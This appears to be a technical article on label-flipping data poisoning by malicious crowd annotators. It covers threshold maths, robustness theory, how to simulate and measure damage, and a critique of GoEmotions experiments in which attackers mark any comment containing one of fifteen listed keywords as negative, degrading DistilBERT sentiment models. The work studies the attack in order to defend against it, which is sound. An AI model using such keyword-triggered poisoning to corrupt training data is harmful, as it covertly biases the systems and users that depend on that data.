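If attackers reverse their own honest reading, a label matches the consensus with probability (1 − q)(1 − e) + qe. The last term is there because an attacker with a minority opinion ends up supporting the majority by reversing it. Subtracting the probability of the opposite label gives the margin by which the consensus leads:

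margin = (1 − 2q)(1 − 2e)

Honest disagreement reduces the lead, but only eliminates it when *q* reaches 50%. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) uses an equivalent formula for random flips. If a fraction η of clean labels are positive and each label flips with probability ρ, the positive fraction becomes (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ. Flipping multiplies the fraction's distance from one half by 1 − 2ρ, so the majority label stays the same while ρ is below 50%.

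Attackers who all push one label do better. Suppose the consensus is "not negative", and they mark the text as negative whatever they think of it. The negative share is then q + (1 − q)e, because the sincere minority votes with them. It reaches one half when

q = (1 − 2e) ÷ (2(1 − e))

The next table gives the share of annotators who must attack to reach this point.

| Honest disagreement *e* | Attackers needed if they always tamper | Attackers needed if they tamper half the time |
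|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

These are the thresholds for a large number of votes. With only five, failure is gradual, as in this example of a comment that 20% of genuine annotators find negative:

| *q* | Expected share of negative labels | Chance that five votes make it negative |
|---|---|---|
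| 0% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 28% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 36% | 25.1% |
| 30% | 44% | 38.9% |
| 40% | 52% | 53.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 68.3% |

The same attack strengthens the correct result on texts that most people do find negative. Across a dataset, it therefore changes the most contested non-negative texts first. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a result that shows which ones. When the flip rate depends only on the true label, the best classifier for the noisy data is the same as the best one for clean data, except that it uses a different cutoff. If attackers turn a fraction *q* of labels negative, their formula puts the cutoff at

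(1 − 2q) ÷ (2(1 − q))

When *q* is 25%, the classifier will call a text negative if more than one third of genuine annotators would, instead of more than half.

Developers who knew *q* could undo this. Natarajan and colleagues show how to restore the original cutoff by weighting the two kinds of mistake. Here, a text would be called negative only when more than (1 + *q*)/2 of its labels are negative, or 62.5% when *q* is 25%. On artificial data with 40% of labels corrupted, their methods still reached over 88% accuracy. But developers would rarely know *q*, and with a keyword attack they would also need to know which texts to correct.

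In *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman study whether a score that penalises disagreement can tell honest workers from adversaries who always give one label. When the items are split evenly between the two true labels and many workers judge each item, the score stops working at the same attacker share as the vote. A perfectly accurate worker then gets a lower penalty than the adversaries only if the honest share of the crowd exceeds 1/(1 + μ), where μ is the honest workers' average reliability, equal to 1 − 2*e*. If *e* is 20%, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be honest, so the adversaries must stay below 37.5%.

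With more than two labels, attackers may need even fewer votes. Suppose half of the genuine annotators label a comment as amusement and half as surprise. Attackers who all choose anger win once they supply more than a third of the labels. More generally, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that if a text has up to ℓ acceptable labels, an unacceptable label can win only if at least 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes are unacceptable.

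### Training on every label

Ferdinan and Kocoń's baseline model learns from every label separately, by minimising squared error. For a text whose labels have the average μ, the expected squared error of a prediction *f* is

(f − μ)² + the variance of the labels

The model cannot change the variance, so its best prediction is μ. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) derives the same result for noisy ratings.

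Let *h* be the share of genuine annotators who would call the text negative. After attackers have set a fraction *q* of the labels to negative, the average is

(1 − q)h + q = h + q(1 − h)

This is a special case of a formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* for flip rates that can vary with both the text and its true label. The attack raises the prediction by *q*(1 − *h*), so it has the largest effect on texts that nobody honestly finds negative. In the example above, where *h* is 20%, the model predicts the expected share of negative labels. Its prediction rises from 0.20 to 0.28 when *q* is 10%, and to 0.60 when *q* is 50%.

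Ferdinan and Kocoń's attackers set the other three sentiment groups to 0, so the prediction for each falls from *h* to (1 − *q*)*h*, where *h* is now the honest share for that group.

To find the effect on R², compare the predictions with genuine annotators' labels. A clean model that predicts *h* already makes some errors, because it gives one answer to people who disagree. These errors balance, with the prediction too high for some annotators and too low for others. A small shift therefore increases some errors and reduces others by almost the same amount. What remains is the square of the shift, q²(1 − h)². If every text is a target, the loss of R² on the negative label is

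q² × ((1 − a) ÷ a + R²_clean)

where *a* is the share of all genuine labels that are negative and R²_clean is the score without an attack. For a label that attackers set to 0, the fraction inside the brackets is inverted, so the loss is q² × (a ÷ (1 − a) + R²_clean), with *a* and R²_clean for that label.

The next table assumes that each of the four sentiment groups applies to 25% of the labels and has a clean R² of 0.25.

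| *q* | R² for negative | R² for each other group | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 30% | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 40% | −0.27 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 50% | −0.56 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

The first 10% of tampered labels lowers the average R² by about 0.01, and the last 10% lowers it by about 0.11. The damage accelerates without a threshold because each equal increase in the tampered share *q* moves the predictions by the same distance, but squared error grows with the square of the total distance. Since *q* is the attacker share *m* times the tampering probability *p*, halving either *m* or *p* cuts the loss in R² to a quarter.

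The negative group is damaged most because it is the only one the attackers push upwards. Three quarters of its honest labels are 0, so there is much more room to raise its average label than to lower it. The average over all four groups can therefore hide serious damage to the attackers' target.

The predicted probabilities also become inaccurate before the winning label changes. If 10% of genuine annotators find a text negative and *q* is 30%, the model predicts 0.37. A 0.5 cutoff still gives the right label, but the prediction is nearly four times the genuine share. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that some kinds of label noise can leave accuracy intact in large datasets while making the predicted probabilities unreliable. Developers who check only accuracy could miss an attack that has lowered R² considerably.

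If attackers target only some texts, the tampered share of the whole dataset predicts the damage poorly. If attackers set 5% of all labels to negative and spread these over every text, R² for the negative group falls by about 0.008. If they put them all on a tenth of the texts, *q* on those texts is 50%, and R² over the whole dataset falls by about 0.08. The second figure assumes that the targeted texts have the same mix of honest labels as the others and that the model can recognise them, for example by a keyword. A model that couldn't recognise them would spread the shift over all texts, and its R² would fall much less.

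**If the model does not learn the average exactly**, the early damage can be larger or smaller. Suppose its clean prediction for a text already differs from *h* by *b*. The attack then adds

2bq(1 − h) + q²(1 − h)²

to the squared error. The first term grows in proportion to *q*, so for a small attack it can outweigh the second. If the model already overestimates how negative a text is, the attack does harm from the start. If the model underestimates it, a small attack can even improve the prediction. Real models have errors like these, because they see only a few labels per text and must generalise from similar ones. This could be why the GoEmotions baseline lost R² at a fairly steady rate before a sharp final drop, and not along a smooth curve.

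### How many attackers a crowd can tolerate

The limit of one half also appears in theoretical work on tasks with one right answer. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) reviews a model in which labels are randomly made available to an attacker, who chooses whether to change each one. This is similar to a platform that assigns texts at random, with *m* as the chance that a label comes from an attacker. If *m* is below one half, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training labels will find a good one if it has enough data. The data it needs grows with 1/(1 − 2*m*)², the same factor as for votes.

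Letting the attacker choose which available labels to flip does not increase this amount. Each label the attacker leaves alone lowers the true rule's mistake count by one and any wrong rule's count by at most one, so no wrong rule gains on the true one. Honest disagreement does reduce the tolerance, because sincere minority labels add to the tampered ones. The thresholds for sentiment can therefore be well below one half.

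The guarantee also no longer holds when attackers can choose which texts they label, as they might on a platform where annotators pick their own tasks. Diochnos gives an example in which flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels produces an error rate of 10%. The attacker selects groups of examples that the learner must treat alike, together covering 10% of the data, and flips just over half of the labels in each group.

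One half is hard to exceed without outside information. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) point out that some models that jointly estimate annotators' abilities and the true labels have a "label-flip symmetry", meaning that reversing every inferred label and treating every good annotator as a bad one can fit the votes equally well. Their method starts from the majority vote, which helps it choose the right solution only if the majority is usually right.

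Practical methods may fail at lower attacker shares. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a pool of 40 normal workers and five experts, then added up to 40 adversaries. A weighted majority vote became less accurate than a plain one when adversaries made up about 30% of the pool. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries reached about 35% of the pool, though their results varied more from run to run as the number of adversaries grew.

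### Who labels which texts

A guarantee that holds when "almost half" of the crowd is malicious can still depend on how developers distribute the work. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, note that the guarantee in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* requires each worker to answer all or most of the questions. In GoEmotions, the average annotator labelled only about 4% of the comments, well short of that requirement.

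Ma and Olshevsky's own method works with sparser data. It estimates workers' reliability from how often pairs of them agree, and discards the most extreme estimates at each step. Its success depends on how many adversaries each worker shares tasks with, and on how well shared tasks connect the rest of the crowd. If each worker shares tasks with at most *F* adversaries, then roughly 2*F* + 1 links must join the parts of the network. A few attackers who share tasks with many workers can therefore do more damage than a larger number who share tasks with only a few.

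Jagabathula and colleagues proved that colluding attackers can pass for an equal number of honest annotators, which also limits what any aggregation method can recover. If a method uses only the labels, and the honest annotators who labelled a set of texts do not outnumber the attackers, then attackers who know the honest answers can make the method mislabel half of the set. For example, if the same three honest annotators label a batch of 1,000 texts, three attackers who also label it could make the method mislabel 500 of them. In a crowd of 82, three attackers would be less than 4% of the annotators.

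### When attackers are the majority

Developers can sometimes tolerate a hostile majority if they have a trusted source of labels. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to select high-quality items from a large collection. Only a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and α can be less than one half. The manager succeeds by personally checking a small number of items, which does not grow with the size of the crowd. But the number of items each rater must judge grows with 1/α³. If the reliable share falls from 50% to 25%, each rater must judge about eight times as many.

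Another approach is to remove annotators in rounds. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that this can work even if each round removes some genuine annotators, as long as it removes a larger fraction of the attackers. Suppose a crowd has 30 genuine annotators and 70 attackers, and each round removes 10% of the genuine annotators and 60% of the attackers. After one round, 27 genuine annotators and 28 attackers remain. After two rounds, about 24 genuine annotators and 11 attackers remain, so majority voting works.

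The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) needs only one annotator whom the developer knows to be honest. It divides the crowd into two groups by patterns of agreement and treats the group containing that annotator as honest. In principle, it requires more than *K*² honest annotators for a task with *K* classes, however many attackers there are. With four classes, 17 honest annotators among 82 could be enough. Without a known honest annotator, the method treats the larger group as honest, so the limit on the attackers' share returns to one half.

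That result assumes that honest annotators' errors are independent given the true label. In sentiment labelling, people who share a background or an opinion may disagree with the majority on the same texts. The method could then group them with the attackers, or treat their reading as the honest one if the trusted annotator shares it.

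## How an attack is simulated and its damage measured

Researchers rarely know which annotators in a real dataset were malicious. To study label flipping, they usually start from labels they trust and add the attack themselves:

1. Take real annotations, with a record of who supplied each one.
2. Choose the attackers, usually at random.
3. Apply a flip rule to their labels, such as marking every text with a keyword as negative.
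4. Train the same kind of model at several attacker shares, including zero.
5. Test each model on labels that nobody has changed.

The damage is the difference in score between the model trained without attackers and each model trained with them. It depends on choices at every step of the experiment, so two studies of a "10% attack" may measure different things.

### Converting annotators or adding new ones

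Ferdinan and Kocoń convert existing annotators into attackers by overwriting their labels on keyword texts, so a 10% share means 8 of the 82 GoEmotions annotators. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, leave the existing labels alone and add new accounts. To make a fraction α of the final crowd malicious, they add

αU ÷ (1 − α)

attackers to *U* honest annotators, rounded down. One of their datasets has 38 annotators who rated the emotion in short texts, so a 10% attack adds 4.

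The next table applies both methods to a crowd of 82.

| Attacker share | Annotators converted | Honest annotators left | Attackers added | Honest annotators left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 74 | 9 | 82 |
| 20% | 16 | 66 | 20 | 82 |
| 50% | 41 | 41 | 82 | 82 |

Fang and colleagues consider adding malicious accounts more realistic than altering the data of normal workers. That is true of an open platform where anyone can register. But if a project pays for a fixed number of labels, each attacker takes a place that an honest annotator could have filled, so altering the data of normal workers is the better model.

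Conversion does harm both by adding false labels and by removing honest ones. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, used a control that separates these two effects. They flipped the labels of 2% to 11% of the training examples in two datasets, one of molecules and one of emails. They trained one model on the flipped data and another on the same data with the flipped examples removed. The table shows average recall, the share of the attacked class that the model still finds.

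| Training data | Molecules | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.940 | 0.914 |
| Attacked examples removed | 0.841 | 0.874 |
| Attacked examples flipped | 0.793 | 0.804 |

Simply removing the attacked examples would have caused about two thirds of the loss on molecules and over a third of the loss on emails. In a crowd-labelled dataset, this part of the loss is probably smaller, because other annotators' honest labels for the same texts remain.

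Adding accounts requires more decisions, such as how many texts each new account labels. Fang and colleagues limit the number of attackers on each targeted text so that honest annotators are always the majority. New accounts also have no honest labels to flip, so the researcher must invent some or use a rule that doesn't need them. With conversion, the researcher still has the original labels and can count how many of the tampered ones are false.

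Percentages can also mislead when datasets differ in size or balance. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a 2020 benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, found that poisoning the same percentage of the data had different effects in datasets of different sizes. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), an attack on a model that identifies vehicles by sound flipped 48 labels from "truck" to "car". That was 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. A study should therefore report the number of tampered labels and their share of the targeted group, as well as the share of annotators who are malicious.

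### Clean test labels

If attackers' labels remain in the test set, a model can score higher for having learned the attack. Suppose the test set has 200 labels on texts about the government. Genuine annotators supplied 100 of them, all "not negative", and attackers supplied 100, all "negative". A clean model that labels every text "not negative" and a poisoned model that labels every text "negative" each match 100 labels, so both score 50%. On the genuine labels alone, which are all correct, the clean model scores 100% and the poisoned model scores 0%.

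Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poison the training data and keep the test set clean. Ferdinan and Kocoń take all their test labels from a control group, the half of the annotators who never attack. This group stays the same at every attacker share, so changes in the score don't come from testing on different annotators' labels.

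### Poisoned validation labels

In a real attack, false labels would usually reach the training set and also the validation set, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. To reproduce this, Ferdinan and Kocoń leave attackers' labels in both sets.

Validation labels can still be reliable for choosing a classifier when some of them are false. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove this under two conditions: the chance of each wrong label depends only on an item's true class, and the right label remains the most common one within each class. A perfect classifier then has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels too. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is at least a 99% chance that the measured accuracy overstates the expected accuracy on such labels by no more than 4.8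 percentage points.

Keyword flipping breaks the first condition because the chance of a false label depends on the text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 validation texts are about the government, no honest annotator would label any of them negative, and attackers have changed 60 of their labels to "negative". A model that classifies these texts correctly matches 40 of the labels, while a poisoned model that labels them all negative matches 60. If the two models do equally well on the other texts, the poisoned one scores two percentage points higher and the developer chooses it, even though only 6% of the validation labels are false.

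Tampered labels distort squared error more easily, because it is lowest when a model predicts the average label. If attackers have tampered with the same fraction of training and validation labels, the model that has learned the attack most exactly gets the best validation score, even when attackers are far from a majority.

Ordinary labelling errors can also lead to choosing the worse model. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compares two image classifiers that scored 46.5% and 45.9% on noisy validation labels. On the true labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%. In *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024), choosing a model by noisy labels lowered accuracy by 3.93 points on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and by 15.93 points on another language task.

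In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tuned 13 methods for learning from crowds on 35 variants of real datasets, including film-review sentiment, using only the crowd's own labels for validation. The methods performed only slightly worse than when tuned with true validation labels, and clearly better than with default settings. But the datasets contain mostly ordinary human error, so the results don't show that tuning would work against a coordinated keyword attack. The ranking of the methods also depended on how the researchers tuned them, so a defence can look better than its rivals because of its settings.

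Retuning can reduce the damage if the validation labels are clean. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) points out that poisoned training data change which settings work best, so experiments that ignore this overestimate the attacker's power. It assumes the developer has a small clean dataset for tuning. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) similarly assumes about ten clean examples per class, which would be 40 texts for the four sentiment groups. If 5% of texts mention the government, only about two of the 40 would, too few to reveal an attack on that subject.

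Another option is to stop training early without using validation labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, track how much a model's predictions on its training examples change during training. They stop when the changes are smallest, which tends to be just before the model starts to memorise wrong labels. Their method targets label noise in general. A model might learn a false association with a common keyword early, like any other simple pattern, in which case early stopping would not prevent it.

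The reported score should be one that developers could have obtained, whatever method they use. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the best test accuracy reached during training, the average over the last few rounds, and the test accuracy at the point where accuracy on the noisy validation set peaked. Only the last reflects a realistic choice, because a developer with no clean test set cannot see when test accuracy is highest.

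### Choosing a measure of damage

Accuracy and R² over all test texts are useful for measuring the damage from attacks that aim to degrade the whole model, but they can miss an attack on one subject.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 texts, of which 600 are negative and 1,400 are not. Forty of those 1,400 mention the government. Attackers have caused the model to classify all 40 as negative, without affecting its other classifications.

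| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 texts | 85.0% | 83.2% |
| Correct on the 600 negative texts | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Correct on the 1,400 other texts | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Correct on the 40 government texts | 90% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 100% |

The model now misclassifies every text about the government, but its overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.8 points. A developer could easily mistake this drop for random variation, since the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 85% on 2,000 texts is about 1.6 points either way.

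Scores for each class help reveal an attack on a whole class. In Dahme's experiment, overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% while the model misread 95.7% of trucks as cars, so a separate score for trucks would have exposed the attack. These scores help less when attackers target texts containing a keyword, because the 40 government texts are only a small part of the non-negative class.

The measured damage also depends on which score a researcher reports. When Bena and colleagues flipped labels away from one class, average recall for that class fell from about 0.93 to below 0.80. Accuracy fell only from about 0.92 to 0.86, and precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, did not fall.

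The attack success rate is the fraction of targeted test items that the model puts in the attackers' chosen class. Khan and Abusaqer count only items that don't already belong to that class. Otherwise, if 40% of government texts really were negative, a perfect model would have a 40% attack success rate. The rate also has to be compared with the clean model's, because ordinary mistakes can also count as successes. In the example above, the attack raised the rate by 90 points, not 100.

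Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with handwritten digits show why one score isn't enough to measure an attack's damage. They added a small white square to 5% of the training images and labelled those images as zeros. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, then classified every non-zero digit with a square as a zero, but its accuracy on normal images stayed at about 95%.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measures the damage from plain label flipping by accuracy on clean test items. For attacks with a trigger, it measures the success rate and, separately, accuracy on items without the trigger. Keyword flipping also needs both the success rate and the separate accuracy score, even though the attackers change only labels.

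Researchers can also measure damage before training any model. Fang and colleagues average the squared change that the attack causes in each targeted text's combined label. If an attack moves one text's combined sentiment score from 20 to 30, the error for that text is 100. Because this measure compares the label with its value before the attack rather than with the truth, an attack that corrected the honest crowd's mistake would still count as damage.

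### Repeated runs and chance

Results vary with the choice of attackers, the division of the data into training and test sets, and the random starting point of training. Repeating an experiment shows the effect of only those factors that the researcher varies between runs. Bena and colleagues averaged five repetitions, but they used the same division of the data each time and chose the attack's targets by a fixed rule. Their average is therefore little help in estimating how the result would change with different test data.

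Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, the number that fixes all random choices in a program, so some of their results are hard to interpret. On images of clothing, one linear classifier lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped and 6.0 points with 20%. Doubling the attack is unlikely to have helped the model, and a difference of this size could easily be chance. Fang and colleagues averaged 50 trials, which is a much firmer basis for comparing attack sizes.

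Reporting the best run instead of the average can hide damage. Ferdinan and Kocoń repeated their first experiment five times and analysed the best result for each setting. In their second, they averaged results across ten folds, or rotating divisions of the data. If results are normally distributed, the best of five runs averages about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If a clean model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a poisoned model's have 3, taking the best run adds about 1.2 points to the first score and 3.5 to the second, so the attack appears about 2.3 points less harmful than it is on average.

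Ferdinan and Kocoń also used t-tests to check whether differences between models were larger than chance would explain. They treated the models' results as independent, but cross-validation results are related because the training sets of different folds overlap. This can make differences look more significant than they are. Testing many combinations of models and attacker shares also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 20 comparisons with no real difference will yield one "significant" result on average. A difference that is not significant may still be real, especially with only ten folds.

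### What simulated attackers leave out

Simulated attackers usually follow one fixed rule, while real ones may adapt when a platform rejects some of their work. A defence that works against a fixed rule may fail once attackers know about it, so researchers should state which attackers they have not tested. *SAGE* (2026), which finds poisoned examples by their similarity to verified ones, does not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the verified examples. It also notes that attackers could make their examples less alike, though each would then do less harm.

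Real attackers get tired. They may overlook a keyword, forget which label to give or stop halfway through, whereas a simulated attacker with a tampering probability of 100% mislabels every text that contains the keyword. If real attackers overlook one in ten of these texts, their tampering probability is at most 90%. These lapses reduce the damage but make the attackers look more like ordinary careless annotators.

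Most simulations also leave out coordination among attackers. Fang and colleagues compared attackers who submit random values with coordinated ones who know some or all of the honest labels, and found that the coordinated attackers generally did more damage.

When attackers are chosen at random, the average damage can understate the harm the worst group could do. Ferdinan and Kocoń's experimental group had 41 annotators with very unequal workloads, and there are about 96 million ways to choose 8 attackers from it. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, searches for the most damaging set of examples to poison instead of drawing one at random.

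Other simulations give attackers too much power. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, criticises experiments in which an attack is designed and measured on the same test items. A real annotator would not know those items, so it is fairer to design the attack on separate validation data and measure the damage on texts not used in the design.

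## The GoEmotions experiments: one model for everyone against models that know the annotator

In two experiments on GoEmotions, Ferdinan and Kocoń compared their text-only baseline with two personalised models. In experiment 1, half of the annotators were attackers, and the researchers varied how often each one tampered. In experiment 2, attackers tampered every time, and the researchers varied how many there were.

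### The keyword attack

The simulated attackers react to 15 keywords, which the researchers picked from the 500 most frequent words in the dataset: man, men, guy, guys, fuck, fucking, shit, hell, dumb, racist, god, religion, government, reddit and subreddit. When an attacker tampers with a comment containing one of these words, it sets the negative label to 1 and the other three to 0, whatever the annotator originally chose.

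Comments containing "dumb" or "racist" are probably negative already, so tampering would change few of their labels, while a comment containing "guys" could express any emotion. Ferdinan and Kocoń do not report how many tampered labels differed from the originals, so the share of false labels is lower than the share of tampered labels by an unknown amount.

Only about 9% of the annotations in GoEmotions (18,326 of 211,225) are on keyword texts. Experiment 1 uses only these. For experiment 2, the researchers first dropped annotations without a sentiment label and texts with fewer than three annotators, which left 18,198 annotations on keyword texts. They then added the same number from texts without a keyword, favouring the rarer sentiments to even out the mix. Keyword texts therefore make up a far larger share of the data in both experiments than in the full dataset. If half of the crowd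 always tampered with labels on keyword texts in the full dataset, only about 4% of all labels would be affected.

In experiment 1, the model is given only comments with a keyword, so it can't learn that they differ from other texts. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attackers pushing a whole dataset towards "negative". Experiment 2 is closer to a real keyword attack, but the researchers report R² only for both halves of the data together, so their results don't show how much of the harm fell on comments with a keyword.

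In both experiments, all test labels come from the control group, the half of the annotators who never attack.

### How the three models work

Ferdinan and Kocoń built all three models on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of the pretrained language model BERT. They trained each for three passes through the data, adjusting every layer to minimise squared error. Each model outputs four numbers between 0 and 1, which estimate how likely an annotator is to mark a comment as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. For a given comment, the baseline outputs the same four numbers for every annotator.

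**User-ID** adds the annotator's identity to the text as an extra token. In *Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography*, Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz put a token such as "user_1" at the beginning of the text and add it to the model's vocabulary so that the software doesn't split it into pieces. The model learns a list of numbers for this token, as it does for ordinary words, and the token affects how it processes the rest of the comment. If annotator 7 marks every comment about the government as negative, the model can learn to predict negative when "user_7" appears with "government", without applying the same rule to "user_8".

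**HuBi-Medium** comes from collaborative filtering, a technique that recommendation systems use to predict one person's ratings from their earlier ratings and those of other people. The model keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each annotator. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them. For text *t* and annotator *u*, the prediction is

y(t, u) = W_TU (a(W_T x_t) ⊗ a(W_U x_u)) + Σ b_word

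Here x_t is DistilBERT's representation of the text and x_u is the annotator's vector. The weights W_T and W_U convert them into two lists of the same length, and the function *a* makes every entry positive. The model multiplies the lists entry by entry (⊗), and W_TU combines the products into the four predictions. The model then adds a learned bias for each word in the comment, and these biases are the same for every annotator.

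An example with two entries per list shows how this can separate attackers from genuine annotators. Suppose the first entry of a text's list measures whether it contains a keyword and the second how hostile it sounds. A genuine annotator's list is (0.05, 0.8), because they respond to hostility but hardly at all to the keyword. An attacker's list is (0.9, 0.8). To predict "negative", the model multiplies each entry in the text's list by the matching entry in the annotator's list, then adds the two products and word biases of 0.02.

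| Comment | Text's list | Prediction for the genuine annotator | Prediction for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with a keyword | (1, 0.1) | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Hostile, without a keyword | (0.05, 1) | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The model can therefore represent an annotator who labels honestly unless a keyword appears. All annotators share the same word biases, so if attackers push up the bias for "government", the prediction rises for everyone.

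### Why knowing the annotator can contain the harm

Suppose ten annotators label a comment that nobody honestly finds negative, and three of them are attackers who mark it as negative. The baseline's best single prediction is the average, 0.3, which is wrong for all seven genuine annotators. A personalised model can choose a different number fᵤ for each person, so it minimises

Σ (fᵤ − yᵤ)²

where yᵤ is annotator *u*'s label. Now each label affects only the prediction for the person who gave it. The model predicts 1 for the attackers and 0 for everyone else, and the genuine annotators' predictions are exactly right.

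This works even if the model cannot identify the malicious annotators or the false labels. If an attacker falsifies half of their labels at random, the best prediction for that person on such comments is 0.5, but predictions for other people stay at 0. The attacker's honest labels lose much of their value because the model cannot distinguish them from the false ones.

Real models separate annotators less cleanly, because they use mostly the same weights for everyone. Suppose a fraction λ of the shift in the baseline's predictions still reaches the personalised model's predictions for genuine annotators. Squared error grows with the square of the shift, so the personalised model's loss of R² is λ² times the baseline's. A model that lets through a third of the shift loses only a ninth as much R² as the baseline. This is encouraging for the defence, but a small loss of R² can hide a fair amount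 of leakage.

### Experiment 1: half the crowd, tampering more and more often

The researchers tested tampering probabilities of 0, 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50%. Because attackers were half of the crowd, the tampered label rate *q* ran from 0 to about 25%. They used 70% of the annotations for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, which left roughly 900 test annotations from the control group. HuBi-Medium wasn't part of this experiment.

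| Tampering probability | Baseline R² | Points lost | User-ID R² | Points lost | User-ID's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.87% | – | 28.22% | – | 3.35 |
| 37.5% | 19.68% | 5.19 | 27.50% | 0.72 | 7.82 |
| 50% | 13.56% | 11.31 | 26.73% | 1.49 | 13.17 |

The baseline lost almost half of its R², while User-ID lost about a twentieth. User-ID's final lead of 13.17 points overstates its resistance, because it already led by 3.35 points on clean labels by predicting honest differences between people. The other 9.82 points are how much more the baseline lost than User-ID.

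If the baseline's loss follows the squared rule, λ is about 0.36, the square root of the ratio of the two losses (1.49 ÷ 11.31). User-ID would then have let through more than a third of the shift, even though its score hardly changed.

Ferdinan and Kocoń report that User-ID's score changed by between 0.35 and 0.93 points at each step. After three steps it had fallen by 0.72 points overall. Three falls of at least 0.35 would total at least 1.05, so the score must have risen at least once while the attack was getting stronger. Changes of about half a point are therefore probably due to chance.

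**The baseline's losses only roughly follow the squared rule.** The next table compares them with two predictions. The first uses the earlier illustration, in which each sentiment group applies to a quarter of the labels and has a clean R² of 0.25, so the average loss is 1.25 × *q*². The second keeps the squared shape but scales it to match the final measured loss. The first two measured losses are approximate because the researchers give only a typical fall of 1.73 points per step.

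| Tampered label rate *q* | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Predicted loss, scaled to the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | About 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 12.5% | About 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 18.75% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 11.3 | 7.8 | 11.3 |

The rule correctly predicts that the last step does the most damage, but it underestimates the early damage. The measured loss was more than twice either prediction at the first step and still larger than both at the second. Unequal workloads could explain part of the difference in size. If the attackers supplied 55% of the labels instead of 50%, the predicted final loss would rise from 7.8 to 9.5 points. But unequal workloads cannot explain the difference in shape, because a larger share of labels would scale up the whole curve.

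The model's existing errors better explain the early losses, because they can make the damage from a small attack grow roughly in proportion to *q*. Tampering also removes honest labels, starting with the first one changed.

The baseline's score fell by 6.12 points in the last step, compared with 1.73 in a typical earlier step. Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest that the baseline could not converge properly with so many malicious annotations, meaning that training did not settle on a good solution. But this was one step in one experiment, and they analysed only the best of five runs for each setting. The squared rule alone would give a drop of about 5 points in the last step, so most of the drop can be explained without a convergence failure.

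If the baseline's results varied more under attack than User-ID's, using the best run may have understated the benefit of personalisation.

### Experiment 2: more attackers, tampering every time

In these experiments, attackers made up 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of all annotators, and they tampered with every keyword text they labelled. On those texts, *q* was roughly equal to the attacker share.

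| Attacker share | How the three models compared on average R² |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | No significant differences; the baseline had the highest average at 10% and 20% |
| 30% | Both personalised models slightly ahead, but not significantly |
| 40% | Both personalised models significantly ahead of the baseline |
| 50% | HuBi-Medium significantly ahead of both others; User-ID and the baseline not significantly different |

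The lack of significant differences at low attacker shares is weak evidence that the models are equally good. The researchers divided the annotators into ten folds of about eight people, of whom only about four would belong to the control group. With 15% of the texts reserved for testing, each fold's score is based on roughly 270 annotations, so differences of a few points could easily go undetected.

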